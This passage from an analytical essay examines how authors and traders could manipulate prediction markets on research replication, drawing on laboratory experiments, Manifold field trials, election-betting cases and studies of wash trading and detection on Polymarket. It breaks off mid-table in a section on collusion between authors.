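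Many claims will never be tested. Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel (2017), in *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, study markets that forecast the effects of several possible decisions. The organiser carries out some of the decisions and voids the markets on the others, so a trader who manipulated a voided market loses nothing. A research market that refunds trades on untested claims has the same weakness. If one claim in ten gets a replication, the corrector's average gain and the author's average loss both fall from $9.41 to 94 cents. The author's best price is then 95.2%, the same as if her outside payoff were ten times larger, though with a $100 account she could only move the price to 82%.

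In markets like those of 2015, the subsidy Hanson describes amounts to only a few dollars per claim. That may be enough to reward somebody who already knows the literature, but it won't pay for new research.

### Laboratory markets with paid manipulators

Traders should be most likely to correct a false price in laboratory experiments, which remove several of these obstacles. The experimenters know the right price, give the traders as a group enough information to work it out, and pay everyone within a day or two.

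Manipulation had no effect on the market's accuracy in *Information aggregation and manipulation in an experimental market* (2006), by Hanson, Oprea and Porter. Each asset paid one of three amounts. Half of the traders knew one amount that it would not pay and the other half knew another, so together they could work out what it would pay. In some markets, the experimenters gave certain traders a bonus that rose with the median price. In *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (2011), Deck, Lin and Porter explain that the other traders knew the bonus encouraged high prices and allowed for it.

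In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues added observers who watched the trading and guessed whether an asset was worth 0 or 100. Each trader had a clue that was right two times out of three. Manipulators earned a bonus for every observer who guessed a particular target value. They tried to move prices, but this did not make the observers' guesses less accurate.

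In both experiments, manipulators paid for their own trading losses. They also shared the benefits of moving the price, so each had a reason to let the others pay for it. Deck and colleagues removed these restraints. Their market had eight ordinary traders with 300 units of experimental money each and, in most periods, one manipulator with 1,200, a third of the cash. The manipulator knew the true value and earned nothing from trading. Her pay depended only on how much money outside forecasters put on the wrong outcome. The ordinary traders knew that a manipulator might be present, but not in which periods.

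Without manipulators, the correlation between the average price and the best estimate from all the traders' clues was 0.69. It was 0.59 in a second session without manipulators, where the experimenters gave traders more cash to match the total in the manipulated market. With manipulators, it was 0.02. This is strong evidence that a market can fail completely, but each condition had only one session with eight traders, so it is weak evidence about how often that would happen. Deck and colleagues also found that unfilled offers to buy and sell remained informative even when prices did not, but a market run entirely by an LMSR market maker has no such offers.

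In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan ran a larger experiment, with 14 sessions, and also measured what happens when people have to act on the prices. Each session had eight traders and four "managers". Traders had two minutes to buy and sell three assets, one for each possible state, and each asset paid 10 units if its state was true. As in the 2006 experiment, the traders' clues together revealed the true state. The managers saw the transaction prices and voted on a policy. They earned 400 units if they chose the policy that matched the true state, lost 400 if they chose another, and earned 100 if they kept the status quo.

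In about half of the periods, two of the eight traders were manipulators, who earned 1,000 units if the managers chose a policy they knew to be wrong. Everything a trader held in the market was worth 250 units, so a manipulator who lost all of it could still gain 750. Without manipulators, the asset with the highest price matched the true state in over 90% of markets. With manipulators, this fell to 75% if everyone knew they were present, and to 68% if the other traders knew only that there was a 50% chance of manipulators.

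Even the worst of these markets was worth following. A manager who always got the policy with the highest price would have earned about 144 units on average at 68% accuracy, compared with 100 for the status quo. But the managers often ignored the prices or voted against them. When manipulators were present, they earned less on average than if they had never looked at the market. When there were no manipulators but the managers couldn't be sure of that, prices were as accurate as ever, and the managers still gave up 37% of what they could have gained. A funder who suspects authors of trading on their own claims might likewise disregard a good forecast, even if no author has traded.

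The size of the manipulators' incentives probably explains much of the difference between these results. In the 2006 experiment, manipulators had to weigh a bonus against their own trading losses. In Deck and colleagues' experiment they had no losses to weigh, and in Choo and colleagues' the prize was several times larger than anything they could lose. The direction of manipulation also mattered. Traders in 2006 knew that manipulators wanted high prices, but in the two later experiments manipulators favoured whichever outcome was false, so other traders couldn't correct for them by marking every price down. Choo and colleagues also point out that the earlier markets were not fully accurate even without manipulators, so there was less accuracy to lose.

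Research markets resemble the 2006 experiment in that everyone can guess which way an author wants the price to go. In other respects they are closer to the later experiments, because an author's career may be worth far more than the money in her trading account, and in the 2015 markets the organisers gave traders that money.

### A simulated market with one rich trader

Deck and colleagues fixed the manipulator's share of the money at one third. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, by a team based mainly at Oxford, reports computer simulations that vary the share. One hundred ordinary traders bet on an election for 100 rounds alongside one very rich trader, the "whale". In every round, each ordinary trader updates their estimate using a new, noisy reading of the true value, then bets according to the difference between that estimate and the price. The whale has no outside payoff, and its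 estimate stays at 60%, ten points too high, whatever the evidence. Traders deal directly with each other, without a market maker, at a single price, which then moves towards the side with more demand.

The whale needed about 40% of all the money, or 67 times the average trader's budget, to cause a meaningful error. The researchers derive a formula that helps explain why. If each trader's demand is proportional to their budget and to the gap between their estimate and the price, the price settles at the average estimate, weighted by budget. For a whale with a share ρ of the money and an estimate W, and a true value η, the error in the price m is

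m − η = ρ(W − η)

A trader who holds 40% of the money and whose estimate is ten points too high keeps the price four points too high for as long as that share and estimate stay the same.

How quickly the error from a single shock fades depends on how the other traders learn. Each trader gives weight h to the current market price and 1 − h to their own estimate, in which a fraction s comes from their previous opinion. New evidence therefore gets a weight of (1 − h)(1 − s). In the mathematical version, the error generally dies away if this weight, averaged over traders by budget, is above zero. In simulations where a whale held 30% of the money, small or moderate copying of the market price made little difference to the recovery. When traders looked only at the price, recovery was slower and the price oscillated.

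False prices are easier to correct in this model than in a replication market, because every trader gets new evidence about the truth in every round. In a replication market, the published paper doesn't change during trading. Once traders have read it, most have nothing new to learn until the replication is finished, so a false price could last much longer than in the simulation. Well-informed traders did profit from the whale's mistakes, as Hanson would expect. But the simulation fixed the quality of each trader's information in advance, so it can't show whether those profits would encourage more research.

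An author with the same $100 as everyone else could hold forty percent of the money that matters, because only the money that traders are willing to bet on her claim counts. Suppose 17 other traders in the first round of the 2015 markets had divided their accounts evenly among the 23 claims. Together they would have had $74 for hers. If she put her whole $100 there, she would have more than half of the money. If she also bet as though success were certain while the others thought it had a 50% chance, the price under the formula would be about 79%. The others could bring it down by moving money from other claims, but only if they noticed that it was too high.

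## Price manipulation in election markets and field experiments

Traders often fail to correct small price distortions. Rasooly and Rozzi ran their experiment on Manifold, a website where users open markets on almost anything and trade in a play currency, which at the time they could convert into donations to charity. Between December 2023 and April 2024, the researchers chose 817 markets and randomly assigned them to three groups. In one group they bought YES until the price rose by five percentage points, in another they bought NO until it fell by five, and in the third they did nothing. Moving the price in a market never cost more than about $2. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

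The experiment compared the average price in the YES group with the average in the NO group. Markets were assigned to the groups at random, so news should affect both groups equally, and any remaining gap comes from the pushes. The gap started at ten points and fell to 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days, so more than half of it remained after two months.

Play money might make traders careless, so Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment when Manifold briefly offered markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars. They pushed prices up or down by four points in 110 markets, at an average cost of $15.72. The eight-point gap between markets pushed up and markets pushed down shrank to 5.9 points after one day (73% of the push) and 4.6 after six days (58%). Prices recovered faster than in the first experiment, but the real-money markets were also busier. Among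 markets with at least one trade in the previous 24 hours, traders reversed 51% of the push with play money and 43% with real money, so real money doesn't seem to explain the faster recovery.

In the market with b = $100 that opens at 50%, a five-point push costs $10.54. An author who gives her claim an even chance expects to lose only 50 cents on the trade. Suppose she also receives $100 times the price that a funder sees a week later. If three quarters of the push remains by then, it adds $3.75 to her payment. She would profit on average as long as about a tenth of the push remained. Rasooly and Rozzi made only one trade per market, and they expect that someone who kept pushing the price could do better. They also suspect that very large pushes fade faster because the resulting price looks implausible.

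### What made prices harder to move

Rasooly and Rozzi also compared how much of the push traders had reversed after a week in different kinds of market.

| Market feature | Reversed where present or above the median | Reversed elsewhere | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question on Metaculus, a separate forecasting site | 47% | 23% | 0.096 |
| Any trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% | 0.041 |
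| Total trading volume | 31% | 19% | 0.191 |
| Number of comments | 31% | 16% | 0.071 |
| Number of traders | 33% | 17% | 0.056 |

Only one of these differences is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and popular markets may differ from neglected ones in other ways. But all five are in the direction the researchers' model predicts. In their simulations, 11 traders eventually reverse 40% of a push and 61 traders reverse 82%. If every trader adopts the market price as their own estimate, they reverse none of the push. A forecast on another site may help because it gives traders an estimate other than the market price.

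A newly listed research claim has no trading history and usually no forecast on another site. The 2015 replication markets ended up with about as many traders as the average Manifold market in the experiment, which had 27, but a new claim may have none. Rasooly and Rozzi's preregistered plan, *Experimental evidence on price manipulability* (2023), excludes markets with fewer than ten traders or less than a week of trading, so the experiment can't show what happens after someone manipulates a price on the first day. New traders might quickly correct the price, or they might take it as their starting point.

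### Parties that bet on their own candidates

In large election markets, prices have usually recovered much faster. In *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, Rhode and Strumpf (2006) studied New Yorkers' bets on presidential, state and city elections between 1880 and 1944. At the market's peak in 1916, New Yorkers bet $158 million in 2000 dollars, more than twice what the campaigns spent.

Party politicians bet openly, partly as advertising. In 1900, Richard Croker of Tammany Hall, the Democratic Party machine in New York City, placed well-publicised bets on the Democrat William Jennings Bryan, although he privately preferred another outcome. In 1916, Democrats complained that money was being sent to Wall Street to worsen Woodrow Wilson's odds and discourage farmers in northern New York, who followed the betting. Candidates still bet on themselves. In April 2026, the exchange Kalshi banned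 and fined a handful who had done so, according to NPR's *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases*.

Rhode and Strumpf searched newspapers for accusations and found 46. In 19 of these, bettors were accused of deliberately driving the odds away from their proper level. The others concerned fake bets between friends, or offers that the bettor withdrew as soon as somebody accepted, and these had little or no effect on prices. When Republicans were accused of manipulating presidential odds, the Democrat's price fell by about two points and recovered the next day. When Democrats were accused, the Democrat's price rose by about 12 points over two days, then dropped back towards its earlier range.

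Across all races, including state and city elections, prices were still above their earlier range five days after an alleged Democratic manipulation. The smaller races attracted about 40% as much money as presidential ones, so this fits the pattern on Manifold. It is weak evidence, though, because the losing side may have complained about a sudden change in the odds that had a legitimate cause. The newspapers also don't identify the bettors who brought prices back.

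Trade-by-trade records cover two attacks in 2004 on TradeSports, an Irish online exchange that handled over $15 million in trades on that year's presidential election. On 15 October, a single trader's sales drove the price of George W. Bush's re-election from 54% to 10% within minutes. Other traders bought, and three minutes after the attack ended, its effect was no longer statistically detectable. The other attack, a month earlier, lowered the price by 13 points, and its effect remained detectable for about 45 minutes. The exchange blamed "rogue traders" who wanted to drive Bush's price down, and a blogger claimed they hoped to help his opponent, but nobody established the motive.

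Rhode and Strumpf don't regard the October attack as a clear failure. The trader put in about $20,000 and got coverage in the *Wall Street Journal*, where a full-page advertisement would have cost $200,000. Similarly, an author who wants to quote a high price in a grant application needs the price to stay high only until she records it.

In 2000, one of the two researchers placed random bets on the Iowa Electronic Markets to learn what happens when a trade definitely contains no information. The exchange, run by the University of Iowa, is small and uses real money, and its election markets had about a thousand active traders. He made eleven planned trades totaling $3,116, about 2% of all volume, and used a digit of the Dow Jones stock index to decide which party to back. He traded late in the evening, when few people were watching. Contract prices moved by about 4% of their value in the first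 half hour. Other traders undid half of this within two hours and the rest within twelve.

Iowa ran one market on who would win the popular vote and another on each party's share of it. When the researcher traded in only one, the price in the other hardly moved, which suggests that other traders didn't mistake his trade for news. When he traded in both, as somebody with real news would, the effect lasted about a day. Traders who recognise an author's account have much better reason to suspect that she knows something, so they may be slower to trade against her.

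Rhode and Strumpf suggest that corrections have become faster over time, taking days in the old New York markets, hours in Iowa and minutes on TradeSports. The Manifold results don't fit that trend, since the effects of pushes there lasted for weeks two decades later. The number of people watching the price explains the difference better. The size of the experiments also matters, because eleven trades can't reveal a small lasting effect as reliably as pushes in hundreds of markets.

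### The Romney trader on Intrade

A rich trader can hold a price in place even in a large market. Intrade, another Irish exchange, took more than $230 million in wagers on the 2012 US presidential election. Rothschild and Sethi (2015), in *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, obtained the record of every trade, with account numbers but no names. One account bet on Mitt Romney throughout and lost $6.9 million. That account supplied about a quarter of all the money bet on Romney over the market's two years, and a third in the last two weeks.

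Intrade had no automated market maker. Traders posted offers to buy or sell at stated prices, and a price couldn't fall below a large offer to buy until others had sold enough contracts to fill it. On the afternoon of election day, there were offers to buy more than 40,000 Romney contracts at 28% to 30%, and offers to sell Barack Obama contracts at 70% to 71%. In the 90 minutes after 7:30 p.m., the trader spent over $375,000 to keep prices at these levels.

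Meanwhile, Obama's price was rising on Betfair, a British exchange with a nearly identical contract. The trader stopped buying at about 9 p.m., just as Colorado became the last swing state to close its polls. Obama's price on Intrade then jumped to the Betfair level.

Many people were willing to bet against the trader, and the most successful account, which bet mainly on Obama, made $867,000. But these bettors didn't have enough money on the exchange to take all his offers, and they couldn't transfer more at short notice. For the last few months of the campaign, Obama's price was usually five to ten points higher on Betfair than on Intrade. Anyone who wanted to profit from the gap needed separate deposits on both exchanges, in two currencies.

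Rothschild and Sethi consider several explanations for the trader's behaviour. He might have thought that Romney would win. In that case he should have bought the contracts on Betfair, where they were cheaper, although this would have been difficult for an American. Betting on only one side was normal, as 87% of accounts never switched candidates.

The trader might have been hedging investments that would lose value under a Romney presidency, or trying to lift share prices by making Romney look stronger. Both plans required share prices to rise with Romney's chances. But futures on the S&P 500 share index fell slightly when Obama did badly in the first debate. Rothschild and Sethi therefore doubt both explanations, but they can't rule out a plan that involved particular shares.

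Rothschild and Sethi find a political motive more plausible. A respectable price might have kept donors, volunteers and voters from giving up on Romney, and $6.9 million is small compared with the $2.6 billion spent on that year's presidential race. The time when the trader stopped buying fits this explanation well. His return about an hour later, to support Romney at a much lower price, fits it less well, since voting had ended in every swing state by then. Rothschild and Sethi don't claim to have proved manipulation, and they doubt that it helped the campaign, because anyone could compare the two exchanges and people were already discussing whether the price was being manipulated.

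### The Trump trader on Polymarket

In 2024, a French trader whom the *Wall Street Journal* called Théo placed very large bets on Donald Trump on Polymarket, an exchange that uses cryptocurrency. Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Says Trump Whale Identified as French Trader* (2024) puts his spending through four accounts at more than $45 million, while Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *The French ‘whale’ who made massive pro-Trump bets is only doing it*, gives about $30 million. According to Sherwood News, the four accounts held about 25% of the contracts on Trump winning the Electoral College and over 40% of those on him winning the popular vote. The Daily Beast's *How One Polymarket Gambler’s Big Bet on Trump Paid Off* reports that Polymarket's total volume on the presidential election exceeded $3.6 billion. But volume counts a contract every time it changes hands, and on Polymarket it can include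 fake trades.

Théo said he was betting to make money. Others suspected that he wanted to make Trump look like the likely winner, and several accounts can look like several independent buyers. Polymarket investigated and said it found no evidence of manipulation, according to The Block, although the company had an obvious interest in that conclusion.

Théo profited from Trump's win. Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket’s French Whale Scores a $48 Million Trump Jackpot* (2024) estimated that he made $48 million from the four known accounts. A day later, Bloomberg's *French Regulator Examines Polymarket After Bets on Trump* (2024) reported research by the analytics firm Chainalysis that linked him to as many as 11 accounts and an expected profit of over $85 million. Although every trade on Polymarket is public, this larger estimate appeared only after the election.

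Théo's profit is weak evidence that he was an honest forecaster, though it is often taken as proof. An author who pushes up the price of her own claim without any special knowledge still profits if the replication succeeds. Suppose an informed trader would win a bet like Théo's 70% of the time and an uninformed manipulator 50%. One win would then multiply the odds that he was informed by only 1.4. The Romney trader's loss is also weak evidence of manipulation, since a sincere believer would have lost the same amount.

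Théo's position was so large that he couldn't have sold it before the election without crashing the price. But he could wait for the result, which came on a known date and in his favour. Nobody knows what the price would have been without him, so it's impossible to tell whether his buying pushed it too high or, if it did, whether other traders corrected it.

A visible loss can also be misleading. Sethi's *Guessing Games* describes a Polymarket account that spent over $40,000 in a few hours betting that the United States would strike Iran that day. The account paid an average of 15.6 cents per contract, the price rose as high as 55 cents, and no strike came. The owner may have heard about a planned strike that was then postponed, or could have posed as an insider to attract imitators, then bet against them from a second account at the higher price.

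### Conditions that research claims lack

Election traders can recognise a false price by comparing it with new polls, which don't depend on the market, and with prices on rival exchanges. They also know when they will be paid, so correcting a price the day before an election ties up their money for only a day or two.

Research claims rarely have a second market for comparison, new evidence seldom arrives before the replication is finished, and traders can't be sure when that will be. Manifold, with its small markets and casual traders, is therefore a better guide than TradeSports to what would happen to a false price on a research claim. The Manifold results suggest that much of a five-point push in price could last through a two-week trading period.

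Research markets have one advantage over election markets, which is that their prices can't change the effect being studied, such as whether people solve more anagrams after a walk. Sethi told NPR that an election price can become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because a candidate who seems to be losing may lose support.

None of these cases shows how often manipulation succeeds. People noticed the TradeSports attacks because the price collapsed within minutes, and the Romney trader because Betfair showed a different price. If a trader moves a price modestly and nobody corrects it, it looks like any other price. Rasooly and Rozzi could measure the effect of their manipulation only because they had made the trades themselves and had other markets for comparison.

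Comparing prices with replication results wouldn't reliably expose such manipulation either. If authors had raised every price in the pooled data on 103 findings by five points, the increase would be hard to detect, because chance alone makes the replication rate in a sample that size vary by about five points, and the prices were already too high by much more than that.

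## Wash trading and multiple accounts

A funder may judge a price partly by how much trading produced it, since a price of 70% seems more reliable after two hundred trades than after three. An author can fake this trading with wash trades, which are trades between accounts under common control that create volume without changing who bears the risk. She may also run sybil accounts, which are several accounts that appear to belong to independent traders.

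### What fake volume buys

Polymarket's home page lists the markets with the most trading in the past 24 hours first, so fake trades can move a market up the page. *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adds that people often take high volume as a sign that a price reflects the judgement of a large crowd. For a research claim, the false appearance of scrutiny may help a manipulator more than the higher ranking does. On Manifold, prices in markets with more trading seemed to recover somewhat faster after a trader pushed them. A funder therefore has some reason to trust a busy market, but fake volume can make a market look busy when nobody has examined the claim.

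Some exchanges also pay traders for volume. Many Polymarket users expected the company to issue a cryptocurrency and give it to active traders, and the company confirmed this in October 2025. Kalshi, which checks its users' identities, began rewarding volume in September 2025, but only on trades priced between 3 and 97 cents.

*A Midsummer Meme's Dream* (Mongardini and Mei, 2025) found that some creators of joke cryptocurrencies faked activity to qualify for listing on price-tracking sites, then used the publicity to sell to investors. An author whose claim is overpriced has to be more careful, because a higher ranking attracts readers, some of whom may bet against her. She would do better to add fake volume just before trading closes, or on a site where funders see the volume but it doesn't affect the ranking.

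### What fake volume costs

Wash trading takes two accounts on an exchange where traders deal with each other, but only one under the LMSR, because the market maker takes the other side of every trade. In the market with b = $100 that opens at 50%, the author spends $10 on YES, which raises the price to 54.8%, and then sells her 19 contracts back. She gets exactly $10 for them, because the cost of trading depends only on the starting and ending prices. She has added $20 to the volume, but the price is back at 50% and she holds no contracts.

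If she does this 500 times, she creates $10,000 of volume for free. A 1% fee on every trade would cost her $100, the entire balance of a 2015 trading account. The fee would barely affect honest traders. Someone who thinks the probability is 50% and bets against an inflated price would stop when the price fell to 50.5% instead of 50%.

Her only other risk is that someone else trades between her purchase and her sale. If another trader moves the price back to 50% before she sells, she gets $9.09 for contracts that cost her $10. A program that sells within a second of buying would rarely have this problem.

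With a second account, she can also fake a disagreement. She spends $10 on YES from one account and $9.09 on the same number of NO contracts from the other, which brings the price back to 50%. She has paid $19.09 and will collect $19.09 whatever the replication finds, so she loses only the use of her money until settlement. To anyone reading the list of trades, it looks as if a supporter and a sceptic have both studied the claim.

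Yash Kanoria, one of Sirolly's co-authors, told Fortune (2025) that wash trading adds neither liquidity nor information. It cost very little on Polymarket, which charged no transaction fees when Sirolly et al. wrote their paper. They describe 200 accounts with names beginning "MAY" that traded contracts worth $113 million, almost entirely with each other, and lost $57.86 in total. A 1% fee would have cost these accounts about $1.1 million.

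A fee deters wash trading less if the site measures volume in contracts instead of dollars, as Polymarket did, because traders can create volume with contracts that cost a fraction of a cent. A market on whether Nicolae Ciucă would win Romania's 2024 presidential election recorded 326.5 million contracts, worth $2.6 million. Sirolly and colleagues classify 98.5% of this volume as likely wash trading. At that average price, a 1% fee on the money traded would be about 80 cents per 10,000 contracts.

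### What extra accounts add

Extra accounts are most obviously useful when organisers give money to each one, as they did in 2015. If an author could open N accounts with $100 each and put everything on her own claim, she would raise the price from 50% to

1 − 0.5e^(−N)

This is 82% with one account, 93% with two and 98% with three.

Spending it all at once is a poor way to hold the price up, however, because NO contracts are very cheap when YES costs 98 cents, and a sceptic could bring the price back to 50% for $67. The author does better to use her accounts one at a time. She pushes the price to 82% with the first account, and the sceptic pays $49 to restore it. She does the same with the second, and he pays another $49. He then has only $2 left of his $100, so he can do little when she uses the third.

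She can also collect the organisers' money without taking any risk. Suppose traders can't withdraw unspent money and receive only what their contracts pay. She buys a few YES contracts with one account and the same number of NO contracts with another, and keeps alternating so that the price stays close to 50%. This turns the accounts' combined $200 into about 200 YES and 200 NO contracts, which pay $200 whatever happens. The organisers get no forecast from her in return.

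Rules that apply to each account have the same weakness. With a limit of $20 per claim, one account could raise the price only to 59%, but five could raise it to 82%. A ban on trading by authors would also do little if opening another account took only an email address. It could even make matters worse, because other traders can't allow for an author's motives if they don't know she is trading. Polymarket has blocked accounts from trading with themselves since April 2023, but anyone with two accounts can evade that rule.

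Extra accounts can also produce a false track record. If a site publishes how often each account has been right, an author could open 32 accounts and bet on five unrelated claims, using a different combination of YES and NO for each account. There are 32 possible combinations, so one account will get all five right, and another five will get four right.

This costs very little, because half the accounts buy YES and half buy NO on every claim. If they alternate their purchases to keep the price near 50% and each puts about $10 on every claim, they spend about $1,600 in total and collect the same amount. A 1% fee on the purchases would come to $16. The author then abandons the other 31 accounts and uses the one with the perfect record to buy YES on her own claim.

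Each further claim doubles the number of accounts she needs, so a perfect record on ten claims takes 1,024 accounts. This would be difficult in a market that recruits researchers by mailing list, but it is more plausible on an anonymous exchange. The largest cluster that Sirolly and colleagues describe has 109,142 accounts, enough to cover every combination on 16 claims.

A record of large profits is even easier to produce. Two Polymarket accounts, Mazric and Therzia, bought opposite sides of a bet on a baseball game, 33,970 contracts each, and held them until the game was over. Mazric made about $14,900, which looks like a big win on its own, but Therzia lost the same amount. Sirolly and colleagues place both accounts in a cluster of 514 and regard such bets as an attempt to disguise wash trading.

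Such a record could attract imitators. Sethi notes that traders on Polymarket use software to find accounts that may have inside information and quickly copy their bets. In a research market, traders might likewise copy an account that appeared to have predicted five replications, and they would push up the price of the author's claim with their own money.

### Sybil-proofness

A market rule is sybil-proof if nobody can gain by using several accounts instead of one. The LMSR price formula has this property. Suppose the author buys the price up from p0 to p1 with one account and from p1 to p with another. Together they pay

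b ln((1 − p0) / (1 − p1)) + b ln((1 − p1) / (1 − p)) = b ln((1 − p0) / (1 − p))

Splitting a trade between two accounts does not change its total cost, because the intermediate price cancels out. Moving the price from 50% to 70.7% costs $53.48 from one account. If one account moves it to 60% and another moves it the rest of the way, they pay $22.31 and $31.17, which is the same total, and they get the same number of contracts. Wash trading is free for the same reason. When the price ends where it started, the cost is b ln 1, which is zero.

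An author who trades with her own money therefore has no more influence over the price with ten accounts than with one. She gains from extra accounts only when organisers or other traders treat each account as a separate person, as they do when setting endowments and limits or judging track records. A survey that gives every participant the same weight is much easier to manipulate. If 20 people put the chance of replication at 50%, the author can raise the average to 67% without spending anything by answering 100% from ten accounts.

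### The network method

Wash trading is prohibited by law in US financial markets, but it is hard to identify from trading records because day traders and professional market makers also buy and sell constantly and end up holding little. Sirolly and colleagues look at whom each account trades with, because wash traders trade mostly with other accounts that have the same pattern.

Each account gets an initial score, x0, between 0 and 1. This is the share of its trading volume that comes from markets where it closed a position at least once, meaning that it cut its holding by at least 99.5% from the peak. The researchers then update all the scores repeatedly until they stop changing:

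x = (x0 + Bx) / 2

Here x stands for the accounts' current scores, and Bx gives each account the average score of its counterparties, weighted by how much it traded with each. A trade counts as likely wash trading if both accounts' final scores are above a threshold.

In an invented example with three accounts, the author owns A and B. She trades contracts back and forth between them and always closes her positions. An outsider owns C, buys contracts once from A, and holds them until settlement.

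| Account | Trades with | Initial score | After one update | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B (90%), C (10%) | 1 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| B | A (100%) | 1 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| C | A (100%) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

With a threshold of 0.9, the method flags the trades between A and B but not the sale to C. If C belonged to an honest day trader who also closed every position, all three scores would stay at 1 and the method would flag every trade. This problem is mostly absent on a large exchange because day traders there also trade with people who hold their contracts. If a day trader's counterparties have an average score of 0.3, her own score is 0.65. But in a replication market with twenty or thirty participants, honest traders might trade with the same few people repeatedly.

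Sirolly and colleagues choose a separate threshold for each market, between 0.8 and 0.99, at the point where suspected accounts trade least with everyone else. If more than 10% of the suspected accounts' trading volume still involves other accounts, the method flags no accounts in that market.

The method classifies 24.2% of contracts traded on Polymarket between November 2022 and October 2025 as likely wash trading. The weekly share reached about 60% in December 2024, stayed below 5% for most of summer 2025, and rose to about 20% that October.

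Nobody has a list of confirmed wash trades to check these figures against, but payment records provide a partial test. The researchers found 1,028 accounts linked by direct transfers of money, which strongly suggests a common owner, and the method flagged 99.9% of the volume they traded among themselves. The method missed another cluster entirely. In that cluster, an account called monasa traded 6.7 million contracts in one market by selling to three accounts, buying the contracts back and then repeating this with three others. Monasa kept at least 3,000 contracts throughout, so it didn't appear to be closing its positions, and anyone who knows how the method works could do the same.

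The network method also detected no wash trading in Polymarket's three largest markets, which were on whether Donald Trump would win the 2024 election, whether Kamala Harris would win it, and whether Trump would be inaugurated, because no threshold separated suspected wash traders from other traders well enough. The research firm Chaos Labs had estimated that wash trading made up about a third of the volume in the presidential market, so the method may have missed wash trading that did occur.

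### Why the measured shares differ

Other studies of Polymarket report much lower figures. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) uses the network method to remove wash trades before testing whether prices give early warning of geopolitical events. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (Dubach, 2026) counts only the simplest patterns. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) excludes purchases by accounts that traded with very few others. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) searches for closed loops, in which contracts pass through several accounts and return to where they started.

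| Source | What it counts | Trades covered | Suspicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sirolly and colleagues | Trades flagged by the network method | All of Polymarket, November 2022 to October 2025 | 24.2% of contracts |
| Fan and colleagues | The same, with scores computed only on the markets studied | Mostly markets on geopolitical conflicts, to September 2026 | 13.8% of contracts |
| Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe | Purchases by accounts with few counterparties | All of Polymarket, November 2022 to March 2026 | 3.9% of money paid |
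| Dubach | Self-trades, and pairs of accounts that swap sides within about four minutes | 600 markets over 28 days in early 2026 | 0.97% in the median market |
| *Polymarket-v1 Database* | Closed loops of up to five steps | A cross-section of Polymarket markets | 0.0000 |

Much of the difference comes from what each study counts. Sirolly and colleagues' network method flagged 24.2% of volume. When they looked only for pairs of accounts that opened and closed positions against each other within three minutes, they flagged 7.5% of volume in the same data. An algorithm they took from earlier cryptocurrency research, which looks for groups of trades that leave everyone's position unchanged, found about a quarter of the volume that the network method had flagged.

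Wash traders can easily avoid forming a closed loop. In one market, an account bought 95 contracts from an outsider, a group of 16 accounts passed them along in a chain of 985 trades, and the last account sold them to outsiders. An outsider can also break a loop by accident. Two of the MAY accounts had traded the same 7,291 contracts back and forth 90 times when an outsider took one side of the next trade.

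Dubach's 0.97% is the share in the median market, while Sirolly and colleagues' 24.2% is the share of all volume. Their method flagged no trades in over 90% of markets, so their figure for the median market would be zero. Also, 58% of Dubach's markets were about cryptocurrency, where Sirolly and colleagues flagged only 3% of volume, compared with 45% in sports. Dubach found up to 22.2% in a single market and calls his measure a lower bound.

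The 13.8% from Fan and colleagues is close to the 12% that Sirolly and colleagues found in politics markets, so the choice of markets may explain most of that gap. Scores computed from fewer markets could also differ because they omit much of each account's activity in other markets.

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe use a cruder test. They square the share of an account's trading that went to each counterparty, add up the squares, and exclude the account's purchases if the total is at least 0.5. An account that divides its trading equally between two others scores exactly 0.5. In the three-account example, the honest outsider C has only one counterparty and scores 1, so the test would exclude C's purchase. A wash trader who spreads trades evenly over ten accounts scores 0.1 and passes. The test excludes 17.7% of accounts but only 3.9% of the money, perhaps partly because it flags many people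 who traded once or twice.

The loop search deserves the least weight because its developers warn that nobody has checked it against confirmed cases. The 24.2% figure is the best available estimate for the exchange as a whole, although it could be wrong in either direction. It can't be applied to research markets, where the rewards for trading volume may differ.

### Detection when everyone trades with a market maker

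The network method doesn't work in a market run by an LMSR market maker, because every account has the same counterparty. If the market maker's score is m, every account that always closes its positions gets (1 + m)/2, and every account that always holds to settlement gets m/2. The update adds no information beyond the initial scores, so a wash trader gets the same score as an honest day trader.

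Organisers could try to build a substitute network by linking accounts that repeatedly reverse each other's trades, but traders who correct false prices also reverse other people's trades. When one account pushes the price from 50% to 70.7% and another brings it back, the accounts could belong to an author and a sceptic, or to one person. The trades and the total payout are the same in both cases, so a rule against this pattern would also punish traders who keep the price accurate.

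The organisers of a research market have other evidence, such as payment details, login records and account opening times. On Polymarket, the 1,811 accounts that traded with monasa in two markets had all opened within 18 minutes of each other. Organisers can also publish the number of contracts that traders still hold, which Sirolly and colleagues consider harder to inflate than volume. Buying and selling the same contracts adds nothing to that number, and holding equal amounts of YES and NO ties up a dollar per pair until settlement.

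Account records help detect manipulation only when one party controls several accounts. They are less useful if one person can run any number of AI agents with separate credentials, and they don't show whether two authors have agreed to buy each other's claims.

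## Authors who bid up each other's claims

Organisers could ban authors from trading on their own claims, to keep them from pushing up the prices. Even if organisers enforce the ban by checking every trader's identity and allowing one account each, two authors, Maya and Tom, can still get around it by trading on each other's claims. They then form a collusion ring, a group of separate author-traders who agree, openly or tacitly, to support each other's claims.

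Suppose each claim trades in the usual market, with b = $100 and an opening price of 50%. Both authors think each claim has an even chance, and each has an outside payoff of $100 times the final price of their own claim. Maya spends $53.48 to push Tom's price to 70.7%, which loses her $9.41 on average. Tom does the same for her, which raises her outside payoff by $20.71. Each ends up $11.30 better off on average, the same as if there were no ban and each had pushed up their own price.

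### Why the authors keep their word

Maya would do even better if Tom bought her contracts and she didn't buy his. Her average result depends on what both of them do:

| | Tom buys | Tom doesn't buy |
|---|---|---|
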